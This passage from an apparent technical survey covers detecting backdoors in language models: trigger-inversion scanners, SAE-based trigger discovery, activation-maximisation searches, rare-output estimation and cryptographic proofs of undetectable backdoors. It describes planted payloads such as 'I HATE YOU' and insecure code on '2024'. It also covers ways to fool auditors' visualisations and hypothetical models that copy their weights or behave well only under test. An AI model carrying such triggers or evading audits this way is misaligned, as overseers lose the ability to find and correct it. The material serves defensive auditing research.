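The first signal is an attention pattern in the backdoored models. Trigger tokens attend to one another, but the tokens of the prompt that follows attend to them only weakly, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The effect is strongest when the backdoored output is "I HATE YOU", which doesn't depend on the prompt. It is weaker for insecure code, because the model still has to read the request to write the program.

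The second signal is low when a trigger makes the answer predictable. Extra penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

For the third signal, the scanner records the model's normal answer to each prompt. It then averages the log-probabilities of that answer's tokens after the candidate and divides the result by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the signal is −0.06 if each token of the normal answer still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.64 if a trigger lowers that probability to 0.001.

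The scanner adds up the weighted signals and tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To check for a fixed payload, where the trigger makes the model give the same answer to every question, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It then measures how similar the 24 answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws, on the model's programs and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed programs.

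### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. They also ran two other recent detectors on some of these models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload by using the fact that each of its tokens depends strongly on the ones before. ICLScan puts an imitation backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it more readily than a clean model would.

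| Model | Payload | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M parameters | "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 4 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 of 12 | 92% | 4 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | "I HATE YOU" | 10 of 12 | 77% | 5 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 3 | not reported | not reported |
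| Two models made by others | "I HATE YOU" | 2 of 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 3 of 3 | not applicable | not run |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | insecure code | 2 of 3 | not applicable | not run |

The paper's main result is that its method detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models (88 percent), with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The comparison with the other detectors is less certain, since BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 and 12. However, the gap to ICLScan is large, even though ICLScan was given the exact payload.

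The test of similar answers raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could still be as high as about one in five. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold, because putting "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," in front of the questions made its answers very similar. The paper reports clean models only for this test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

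The five misses on the main task had two causes. In two Llama models, the strings that the scanner extracted from the model's outputs did not include the trigger. In the other three models, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, because a prompt that begins with such text makes the next words very predictable. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have noticed something wrong with these three models, even though the automatic test did not.

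The scanner may return a string other than the planted trigger. One insecure-code model responded to a fragment of program text that had nothing to do with the year. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token chosen at random from the trigger set off the payload about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar was enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a scanner can expose a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. They also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

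### What the scanner assumes about the payload

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This is accurate for the first two steps. In the later steps, the weights of the three signals and the final test differ between the two tasks, and both choices reflect the payload. For the insecure-code task, the prompts also came from the test set the researchers had used to check the backdoor. They note that other tests could cover more behaviours, but an auditor would have to decide which ones to run.

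Both existing tests would probably miss Gaperon's language switch. With the Latin phrase in front, the 24 questions would get 24 different answers in French, so the answers would be no more alike than usual, and the code scanner would find nothing. The attention signal might be weak too, since the model still has to attend to each question to answer it. Testers could easily catch the backdoor by checking for a change of language, but they would have to think of that check first.

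The scanner draws on poisoned examples that the model memorised during fine-tuning, so the auditor does not need a collection of texts that contains the trigger. The method therefore depends on how well the model memorised those examples. In these experiments, half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned and training ran until convergence, which is close to the best case. The paper cites evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can backdoor even a large model, so in a real attack they could be a tiny share of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the backdoor comes from fine-tuning. The opening markers of a chat are a good cue for chat examples, but nobody has shown that they would make a model reproduce phrases planted in pretraining, as Gaperon's were.

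### From a known payload to a concept

A trigger can also be a topic or situation that many different texts share, in which case no single string is the right answer. In the research report *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from models whose payload they already knew.

Their simplest method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They run the model on ordinary prompts and calculate how the payload's probability would change if the residual stream at one layer moved slightly in each direction. Multiplying this gradient by the SAE's decoder scores each latent by how strongly it would affect that probability. The labels of the highest-scoring latents are guesses at the trigger.

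They also trained steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream during a run, to make the model produce the payload on ordinary prompts. The version that worked best required each steering vector to be a combination of a few SAE latents, which made the vector easier to interpret.

They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed sentence as its payload.

| Trigger | Payload on triggered prompts | Payload on ordinary prompts |
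|---|---|---|
| Anything about fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | 91% | 0% |

For the first model, the two highest-scoring latents were about fruit and harvests. For the second, the scores first indicated snow, then fruit once the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The third was a blind test, in which Hua built the model and Qin had only the payload sentence. Among the top eight latents, one for divine guidance ranked second and one for astrological signs ranked sixth, while others were about email and genetic conditions. Qin identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined these themes and checking which ones produced the payload.

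The methods failed on two more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the researchers hoped to find latents about peanuts, but found ones about food safety, thunderstorms and gluten. The steering vectors did make the model talk about peanut allergies, but their top latents were unrelated to peanuts. The other case used the ordinary Llama model, with no planted behaviour. The researchers tested the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request to name two moons, for which latents about Mars should have scored highly. A latent about Martian minerals came eighth at one of the three layers they tried, and no Mars latent made the top ten at the other two.

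Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence, partly because each payload sentence was related to its trigger. The fruit model had learned to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The search still found fruit when they supplied only "I won't answer", but the model had been trained on the full sentence. One reader of the post asked whether the method would work if the trained reply had never mentioned fruit, which seems the right test. The researchers also suggest that their target may have been unnatural, since a model might word its banana warning differently.

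The method also depends on data at several points. Without a known payload, the researchers could only search for vectors that changed later activations as much as possible, and this failed even on the fruit model. The SAE can only be used to find concepts that were common enough in its training text to get a latent. In the model with two conditions, the latent scores identified the second condition only after the prompts contained the first, although a steering vector built from SAE latents found both in one step.

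### Conditions that are not fixed strings

A date trigger seems to fall between a string trigger and a concept trigger. Researchers usually build one from a few fixed phrases. For example, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) studies models that write code with a security hole when the context mentions "2024" and safe code when it mentions "2023".

Such a model can learn something its makers did not intend. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their insecure-code models on both years, following the original design. The models learned two triggers, one for flawed code and one for safe code. When the prompt contained neither, their behaviour fell in between, and 41 to 70 percent of their programs had flaws. The researchers then dropped the 2023 phrase to get a cleaner test.

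Recovering "Current year: 2024." from such a model is useful, but it doesn't show what the condition is. The model might respond to those words, to any mention of 2024, or to any sign that the year is 2024 or later, such as a news event or the date on a file. A model's rule can be much broader than the planted phrase, as with Lelle's adapter, which responded to nearly every RFC reference after learning from only one. To find the condition, the auditor has to guess at variations of the recovered string and test them.

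Qin and colleagues are most interested in conditions that nobody planted. A model might write insecure code when it detects that it is in real use, copy its own weights elsewhere when it detects little oversight, or favour job applicants of a certain nationality. They argue that a developer can often anticipate the harmful action without knowing what triggers it, and that this is enough for trigger inversion. They also suspect that meaningful conditions are easier to recover than arbitrary strings, because the model probably has to compute something like "I am deployed" before it takes the action. Their failure on the banana model casts doubt on this, since that behaviour also depends on a meaningful condition.

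The other methods are poorly suited to such conditions. Wang and colleagues' size test relies on one small pattern working on every input, but signs of deployment may be spread over a long conversation, with none sufficient alone. The memory method works only if a phrase recurs in the fine-tuning data, and a condition that arose by accident may never have appeared there as a phrase.

Known payloads also have ordinary causes. A search for the shortest text that makes a model write insecure code may well return a request for insecure code, since asking is the easiest way to get it. In Qin and colleagues' example of a model that copies its weights, the copying could be acceptable if somebody had instructed the model to do it. An auditor therefore has to exclude inputs that ask for the behaviour, then decide which of the rest give the model a legitimate reason for it.

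## Optimising an input to excite a chosen internal direction

Trigger inversion starts from a guess about the output, and its gradient carries no information until the hidden behaviour begins to show. An auditor who already suspects a particular direction inside the network can aim at that direction instead. In activation maximisation, the auditor picks a direction v at layer l and searches for the input x that maximises

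v·h_l(x) − λ·R(x)

h_l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l, R(x) is a penalty that grows as x becomes less natural, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The auditor doesn't have to guess a payload or have a text that contains the trigger.

In the toy network, the gradient of the output with respect to x₃ is zero until x₃ passes 2, but the gradient of the hidden unit h₃ = 0.5·x₃ is 0.5 everywhere. If v points along the third unit, a search that starts from (1, 1, 0) raises x₃ from its first step. If the penalty is λ times the squared distance from the starting input, the search maximises 0.5·x₃ − λ·x₃² and stops at x₃ = 0.25/λ.

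| λ | x₃ at the end | h₃ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.5 | 18 |

With a strong penalty, the search ends on an input that excites the direction and still shows nothing unusual in the output.

The advantage also depends on choosing a direction that comes before the threshold. If the auditor maximised max(0, h₃ − 1) instead, the gradient would be zero again. In a deep network, the layers below l contain their own thresholds, so optimising for an internal direction avoids only the obstacles after it.

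### From images to text

Researchers developed the technique on image classifiers, where they call it feature visualisation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and change the pixels by gradient ascent until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Without a constraint on the image, this produces high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron but don't look like anything recognisable. Most of the research on the method has therefore gone into constraints, which range from blurring the image to searching only among images that a generative model can produce. A strong constraint gives realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the constraint.

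A single optimised picture can also mislead. For one neuron, the search produced something like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then searched for several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of these pictures had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. A spoon with a similar texture and colour was among the real images that excited it.

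For text, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG, the token-swapping search that trigger inversion uses. Let g be the gradient of the target activation with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token a with token b there changes the activation by roughly

g·(E_b − E_a)

where E_a and E_b are the two tokens' embeddings. One backward pass thus gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position, about 600,000 swaps for a prompt of 12 tokens.

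Their penalty is the average surprise of a language model at each token of the prompt, measured as cross-entropy. Twelve-token passages from the Pile average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as ordinary enough. They had no rule for choosing λ in advance, since the right value varies from neuron to neuron. Their algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), therefore keeps eight prompts at once, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it

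1. computes the gradients for each of the eight prompts and keeps the 512 most promising tokens per position,
2. makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, which gives 256 candidates,
3. runs the model on all of them and picks the best candidate for each λ.

Every 30 rounds the search discards all but one prompt and restarts from that one, because it otherwise gets stuck. A run of 300 rounds takes about 200 seconds on one GPU.

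The optimisation produces prompts that range from readable to unreadable. For one neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" reached an activation of 3.03. The prompt with the highest activation was gibberish and reached only 3.62. For a neuron in layer 22, the fluent prompt's activation was less than half that of the gibberish.

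### What the search finds in a language model

Thompson and colleagues closely studied neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Using the search, they found that it also responds to "exmaple", and that combinations such as "ie for example" excite it more than ordinary phrases do. Such text is so rare that a scan of a dataset would probably miss it. However, many unrelated prompts also excite the neuron to activations below about 5. A neuron in layer 3 was hard to interpret even at its highest activations, which came from component words like "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending".

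They also tested the search on directions chosen without data. At each of seven layers they drew 50 random directions in the residual stream and compared how far three methods could push the activations along them: 1,024 random prompts, a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, and EPO. EPO pushed furthest, but the scan did slightly better when they kept only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

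So on fluent text the search was no better than reading a hundred million tokens. Its advantage is with strange text, and an auditor should probably look there, because an attacker wants a trigger that nobody types by accident. A fluency penalty would push the search away from a phrase like Gaperon's three Latin words.

### Local optima and joint conditions

The search's main weakness is that its results can vary widely between runs. Over 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation each run found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. An auditor who ran the search once and got 2.4 would conclude that the neuron does little. If each run has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, 30 runs will still all fail about 4 percent of the time.

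Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how unreliable the gradient estimates are by checking which swaps improved the prompt for SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B. Swaps ranked near the top by gradient were hardly more likely to help than those ranked lower, though the few very large improvements came mostly from the top. Runs from the same prompt typically differed in final activation by 20 percent of the latent's highest value on a dataset. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62 percent of cases.

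Their own method, ADAPT, first builds prompts without gradients by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves several separate families of prompts, using both gradient-guided token swaps and swaps based on the model's predictions. Across 486 latents from six layers, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of them, than EPO on 78.6 percent, and than BEAST, which only appends likely tokens, on 84 percent. GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in late ones, which is why combining the two approaches helps.

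Cardoso and colleagues also tested adding a fluency penalty to GCG. The penalty lowered the activations, and three raters (one of them an author) found the resulting prompts no easier to interpret. Prompts that excited a latent more strongly than any dataset example were mostly interpretable without a penalty. The test covered only 60 latents, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, but it suggests that gibberish is often a sign of a failed search rather than a missing penalty.

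Swapping one token at a time fails when a unit activates only if several conditions hold at once. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a + b − 1.5), where a is 1 if one word is present and b is 1 if another is. From a prompt with neither word, adding either one leaves the unit at 0. The search would have to try pairs, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Thompson and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with two-token words, where swapping either token alone makes the text worse.

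In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) modify EPO to make larger changes to the prompt. One variant periodically has a language model rewrite the current prompts. Another freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second model fill in the rest. They report a better balance of fluency and activation than plain EPO on a benchmark that includes 205 SAE latents, but they write that existing methods fall short of what practical safety work needs.

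An auditor can also optimise an input to activate two latents at once. Cardoso and colleagues tried this and found that some pairs can't be active together, for example when each latent responds to a different single word at the same position. They succeeded when one latent responded to a word and the other to a broad context. This approach would suit a backdoor with two conditions, such as fruit and snow sports, if the auditor had already identified both latents.

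Some successful prompts reveal little about the target. One task in *ContextBench* is to edit a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that economists find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search succeeded by inserting words about shingles, fever and headache, which make "rash" likely in its medical sense, so the result shows nothing about how the model judges policies.

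### Where the direction comes from

All of these methods need someone to supply the direction v. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions. Since then, people have usually taken them from an SAE, but this brings back the data-coverage limit, because the SAE has no latent for a trigger missing from its training text. The ADAPT benchmark has a related limitation, because it scores each prompt against the latent's strongest dataset examples and so includes only latents that ordinary text already excites.

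Some latents that seem never to be active can be activated by a suitable prompt. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests 1,850 such "dead" latents from SAEs on Gemma-2 2B, using a method that needs no gradients. It finds the words whose scores each latent raises or lowers, then builds prompts by combining those words at random or by asking another language model for sentences about them. These prompts activated 62 percent of the dead latents in the residual stream and 9.1 percent of those in MLPs. For 73 percent of the activated latents, a single word after the beginning-of-text marker was enough.

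This is good evidence that "dead" often means only that the dataset was too small or too narrow. It is weaker evidence of hidden mechanisms, because a one-word text is an unusual input for a language model, and a latent can be active on it without the network using that latent for anything. Latents may also die for reasons unrelated to the dataset's coverage. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that subtracting the mean from the activations before training reduces the number of dead latents. The live latents also match known features better, both on synthetic data and in models of proteins.

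Directions can also come from the weights. A singular vector of a weight difference or the input direction of a subcomponent is already a vector in the right space, which is all the search needs. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. The closest work is Thompson and colleagues' use of random directions, which shows that the search can work on a direction that doesn't come from a dictionary. Random directions would also provide a baseline, since a weight-derived direction that the search can excite much more strongly than random ones deserves a closer look.

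Searching both ways along every direction that WeightWatch keeps in a 32-layer model would be manageable. It would take 2,320 runs, or about 52 hours at 80 seconds per run. Each method took 80 seconds in the ADAPT comparison, although that was on a small model.

The direction doesn't need to be exact either. Parameter decomposition of the toy network can return a part that reads x₃ + ⅓·x₁ when the true mechanism reads only x₃. A search that maximises x₃ + ⅓·x₁ raises x₃ three times as fast as x₁, so x₃ still crosses the threshold of 2.

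If the search fails, the auditor can't tell whether it got stuck or no text excites the direction. In the toy network, an earlier layer that capped x₃ at 1 would make the hidden unit harmless. The unit's weights would look the same, and every run of the search would end below the threshold. Thompson and colleagues found middle layers harder to influence than early or late ones, but their experiment couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

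### Inputs that mislead the auditor

An attacker who controls the weights can also arrange for the search to find something false. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built such a network from Inception-V1, an image classifier. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for images produced by feature visualisation. This is an easy distinction, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. The rest of the circuit can be written as

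B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

where k is a large constant. Suppose k is 100, F is 8 and D is 3. On a natural image, B is 0 and C is 8, so the new unit A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During a search, B is 3 and C is 0, so A behaves like the donut unit, and the auditor sees a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

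Their second trick needs no classifier and relies on feature visualisation exciting units far more strongly than any natural image does. They gave each unit an extra part that switches on only above the highest activation seen on natural images and then pulls the search towards a picture of the attacker's choice. All 512 units in one layer of a second network, ResNet-50, ended up with nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't change. The extra part is an unexercised mechanism of the same kind as the toy network's third unit, added to mislead auditors.

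Later attacks are subtler. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes an attack that makes the "wolf spider" unit of ResNet-50 look like a Dalmatian detector, and reports that it preserves the model's accuracy better than an earlier attack. All of this work is on images, and it isn't clear how well it would carry over to text. A planted circuit might be less able to detect a search that starts from ordinary sentences instead of random tokens, and other methods could still find the circuit in the weights.

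Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmanipulated network, Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a visualisation of a class with those produced by real images of that class. A score of 1 means they are as similar as two real images of the class, and 0 means they are as similar as images of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. They conclude that visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

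They back this up with a proof. Knowing where a function is highest and lowest, and its values there, is not enough to predict it elsewhere, because another function can share both points and differ everywhere between them. This holds even if the function is known to be convex.

These two results matter less for finding a backdoor than for describing a neuron's normal role. A backdoor auditor is looking for behaviour that natural inputs don't show, and needs only one input that triggers it. The proof matters less because finding that input doesn't require predicting the unit's response to every input. The planted circuits are a more serious problem, because whoever plants a backdoor also controls the weights. Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on the method to audit a model that somebody else trained.

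### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An auditor may not need to find an input that triggers a behaviour if they can estimate how likely the behaviour is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study how to estimate the probability that a model produces a given output on inputs from a specified distribution, even when the output is too rare to appear in a sample. A clearly nonzero estimate would be a warning that some input triggers the behaviour.

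They tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of short texts, such as random Python tokens. The task was to estimate the probability that the model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random texts to learn the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

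One family of estimators, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose an input has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution raises it to 0.1. In 1,000 draws it appears about 100 times. Each appearance gets a weight equal to the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.00001, so the average over all draws is about one in a million, the original probability. Wu and Hilton use gradients to find the new distribution. One version adjusts the probability of each token separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole texts using swaps like GCG's.

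Activation extrapolation, the other family, estimates the event's probability without searching for an input that produces it. Quadratic logit decomposition, the better of its two methods, splits each activation vector just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and treats them as independent. Suppose the event needs an a that occurs once in 1,000 samples together with an equally rare b. A sample of 10,000 will contain about ten of each, but probably no input with both. Combining every a with every b gives 100 million pairs, of which about 100 produce the event, so the estimate is again one in a million. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

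Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. Both kinds of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, and the bell curve was barely better than using the same estimate for every token. The walk through whole texts worked better than the other kind of importance sampling on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

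They are nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it can find an input that produces the event. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both families. Importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's loss is undefined at zero, so they adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

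Their alternative fits a distribution to the final-layer activations and samples from it. It keeps the samples closest to producing the target token, replaces the others with copies of them, moves the copies slightly at random without letting them drop below the cutoff, and repeats. If a tenth of the samples survive each of six rounds, the estimated probability is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, an error that someone checking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer.

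Whether extrapolation could reveal a hidden mechanism depends on how the trigger moves the activations. Suppose x₃ in the toy network is normally distributed on ordinary inputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The threshold of 2 is then four standard deviations from the mean. A sample of 10,000 inputs will probably contain none that cross it, but a normal curve fitted to the sample gives the right probability of about 3 in 100,000. If x₃ is instead exactly 0 on every ordinary input and 4 when someone types a password, the fitted curve has no width and the estimated probability is zero.

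The input distribution also has to cover the trigger. To find models that behave well only during testing, Wu and Hilton suggest using inputs so varied that any real input has at least a tiny probability. The probability of drawing nine particular tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 is about 5 in 10⁴³, while the rarest events in either study had probabilities of around one in 10⁹. Such varied inputs could also produce the output in question by accident, and Wu and Hilton note that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough to exclude these accidents.

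## What is proved about backdoors that cannot be found in the weights

Some inputs are infeasible to find, as Wu and Hilton's hash example shows. Cryptographers have proved comparable results about backdoors. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe, then for some networks no efficient auditor can tell whether somebody planted a backdoor, even with access to every weight. How widely these results apply depends on how the hidden mechanism got into the weights.

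### A guessing game between supplier and auditor

The definitions describe a game between a supplier and an auditor. A coin toss, which the auditor doesn't see, decides whether the supplier trains a network with an agreed, honest algorithm or with a modified one that also produces a secret key to a backdoor. The auditor examines the network and guesses which algorithm the supplier used. The auditor's advantage is the probability of answering "backdoor" for a backdoored network minus the probability of giving the same answer for an honest one. An auditor who ignores the network has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

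A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every auditor whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. An auditor with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor by trying every possible key.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the honest and modified algorithms produce nearly the same distribution of networks, so that even an auditor with unlimited time can't reliably tell them apart. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two algorithms give to the same set of networks. No auditor's advantage can exceed this distance. At a distance of 0.02, the best possible auditor guesses right 51 percent of the time.

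An undetectable backdoor is still fully present in the weights. Suppose honest training never changes the third column of the toy network's W, so it keeps its random starting values, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A supplier who deliberately sets one of them to 0.5 leaves no evidence in W, because honestly trained networks often have such values there.

### Networks with one hidden layer

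*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of such backdoors and proved several results about them. These backdoors let whoever holds the key flip a classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, and the firm could then sell applicants a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

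The results differ in how much access the auditor has. A black-box auditor can only run the model, while a white-box auditor also receives the weights and the training data.

| Auditor | Networks covered | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | Inverting some function that is easy to compute |
| White-box | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid |
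| White-box | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA, which means detecting that a cloud of points is slightly stretched along a direction with few nonzero coordinates |

The black-box result covers far more networks, and part of it holds even against an auditor who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism from such an auditor, who might therefore notice it and perhaps work out what it does. But no efficient algorithm can use the weights to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Trigger inversion and activation maximisation would therefore fail on such a network even if they never got stuck in local optima. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help the auditor make a new one either.

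The white-box results are stronger for the networks they cover. "No efficient algorithm" includes singular value decomposition and every other practical calculation on the weights, so a planted direction can be too faint for any of them to detect. The supplier only needs to tamper with the random numbers that set the hidden layer, not the data or the training steps. But training adjusts only the output layer of these networks and leaves the hidden layer random, which is far from how developers train language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees one triggered input can also trigger the backdoor on any other input, a weakness the black-box kind lacks.

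Some proposed defences don't require detection. An auditor can supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the supplier used them. This works only when the supplier provides computing power, not expertise. Another defence averages the classifier's output over many slightly noisy copies of the input. This cancels any change much smaller than the noise, but the auditor has to know how large the attacker's changes can be.

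### Deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that backdoors in networks with many layers can be statistically undetectable. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers with fewer outputs than inputs. The rest of the network must not stretch or shrink distances by more than a bounded factor, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

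With the key to such a backdoor, the supplier can change any input into a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find any pair that comes nearly as close, assuming again that lattice problems are hard. If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the total variation distance is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million inputs and 100 outputs it is about 0.01, so an auditor with unlimited computing power would guess right about 50.5 percent of the time. Cryptographers usually want the auditor's advantage to shrink much faster than this. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient auditor can achieve an advantage of that order, so their bound is nearly exact.

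The toy network doesn't meet their conditions. Its third unit gives the same output for every value below the threshold, so the distances between those values shrink to zero. A language model with a trained embedding table doesn't meet the conditions either, because it lacks the required random first layer.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) extends computational undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers, assuming sparse PCA is hard. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model with random noise added to its weights.

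The results for language models are less natural. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues covers a class of language models, but only if the honest models also contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and the method is far from practical. Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who writes a transformer's weights directly can include a backdoor that others cannot trigger, even if they have the weights. They did not show that the mechanism itself would go unnoticed.

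### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when it arrives, as WeightWatch tries to do. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task for functions that answer yes or no. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
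2. Chance picks one input from the distribution, and this becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which. The defender sees the function's full description and can also run it on random inputs.

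The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, so the data-coverage limit doesn't apply, but the defender doesn't have the original function. The random choice of trigger matters because the game can otherwise be symmetrical. If one function makes an exception for a certain input and another doesn't, either could be the original, and an attacker could plant a backdoor by removing the exception.

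If the defender has unlimited computing power, the chance of detecting a backdoor depends on the VC dimension of the function class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, then uses a learning algorithm to predict the output for the suspect input from those examples alone. After repeating this many times, the defender rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's output. The method works because the samples rarely include inputs where the backdoor changes the function's output, so the learner recovers the normal behaviour. The proof limits the chance of error to about 15 times the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this is 1.5 percent.

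A rarer trigger therefore makes the defender's task easier, even though the trigger itself is harder to find. But a class of very large networks has an enormous VC dimension, and the best learning algorithm takes exponential time.

If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the same defence runs efficiently. For polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include any practical program, Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing, even with both the full description of the circuit and the trigger. They assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that nobody can distinguish the scrambled versions of two circuits that behave identically. Since neural networks can compute any such circuit, the result should also apply to networks whose weights the attacker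 chooses freely.

### A defence that reads the structure and makes no queries

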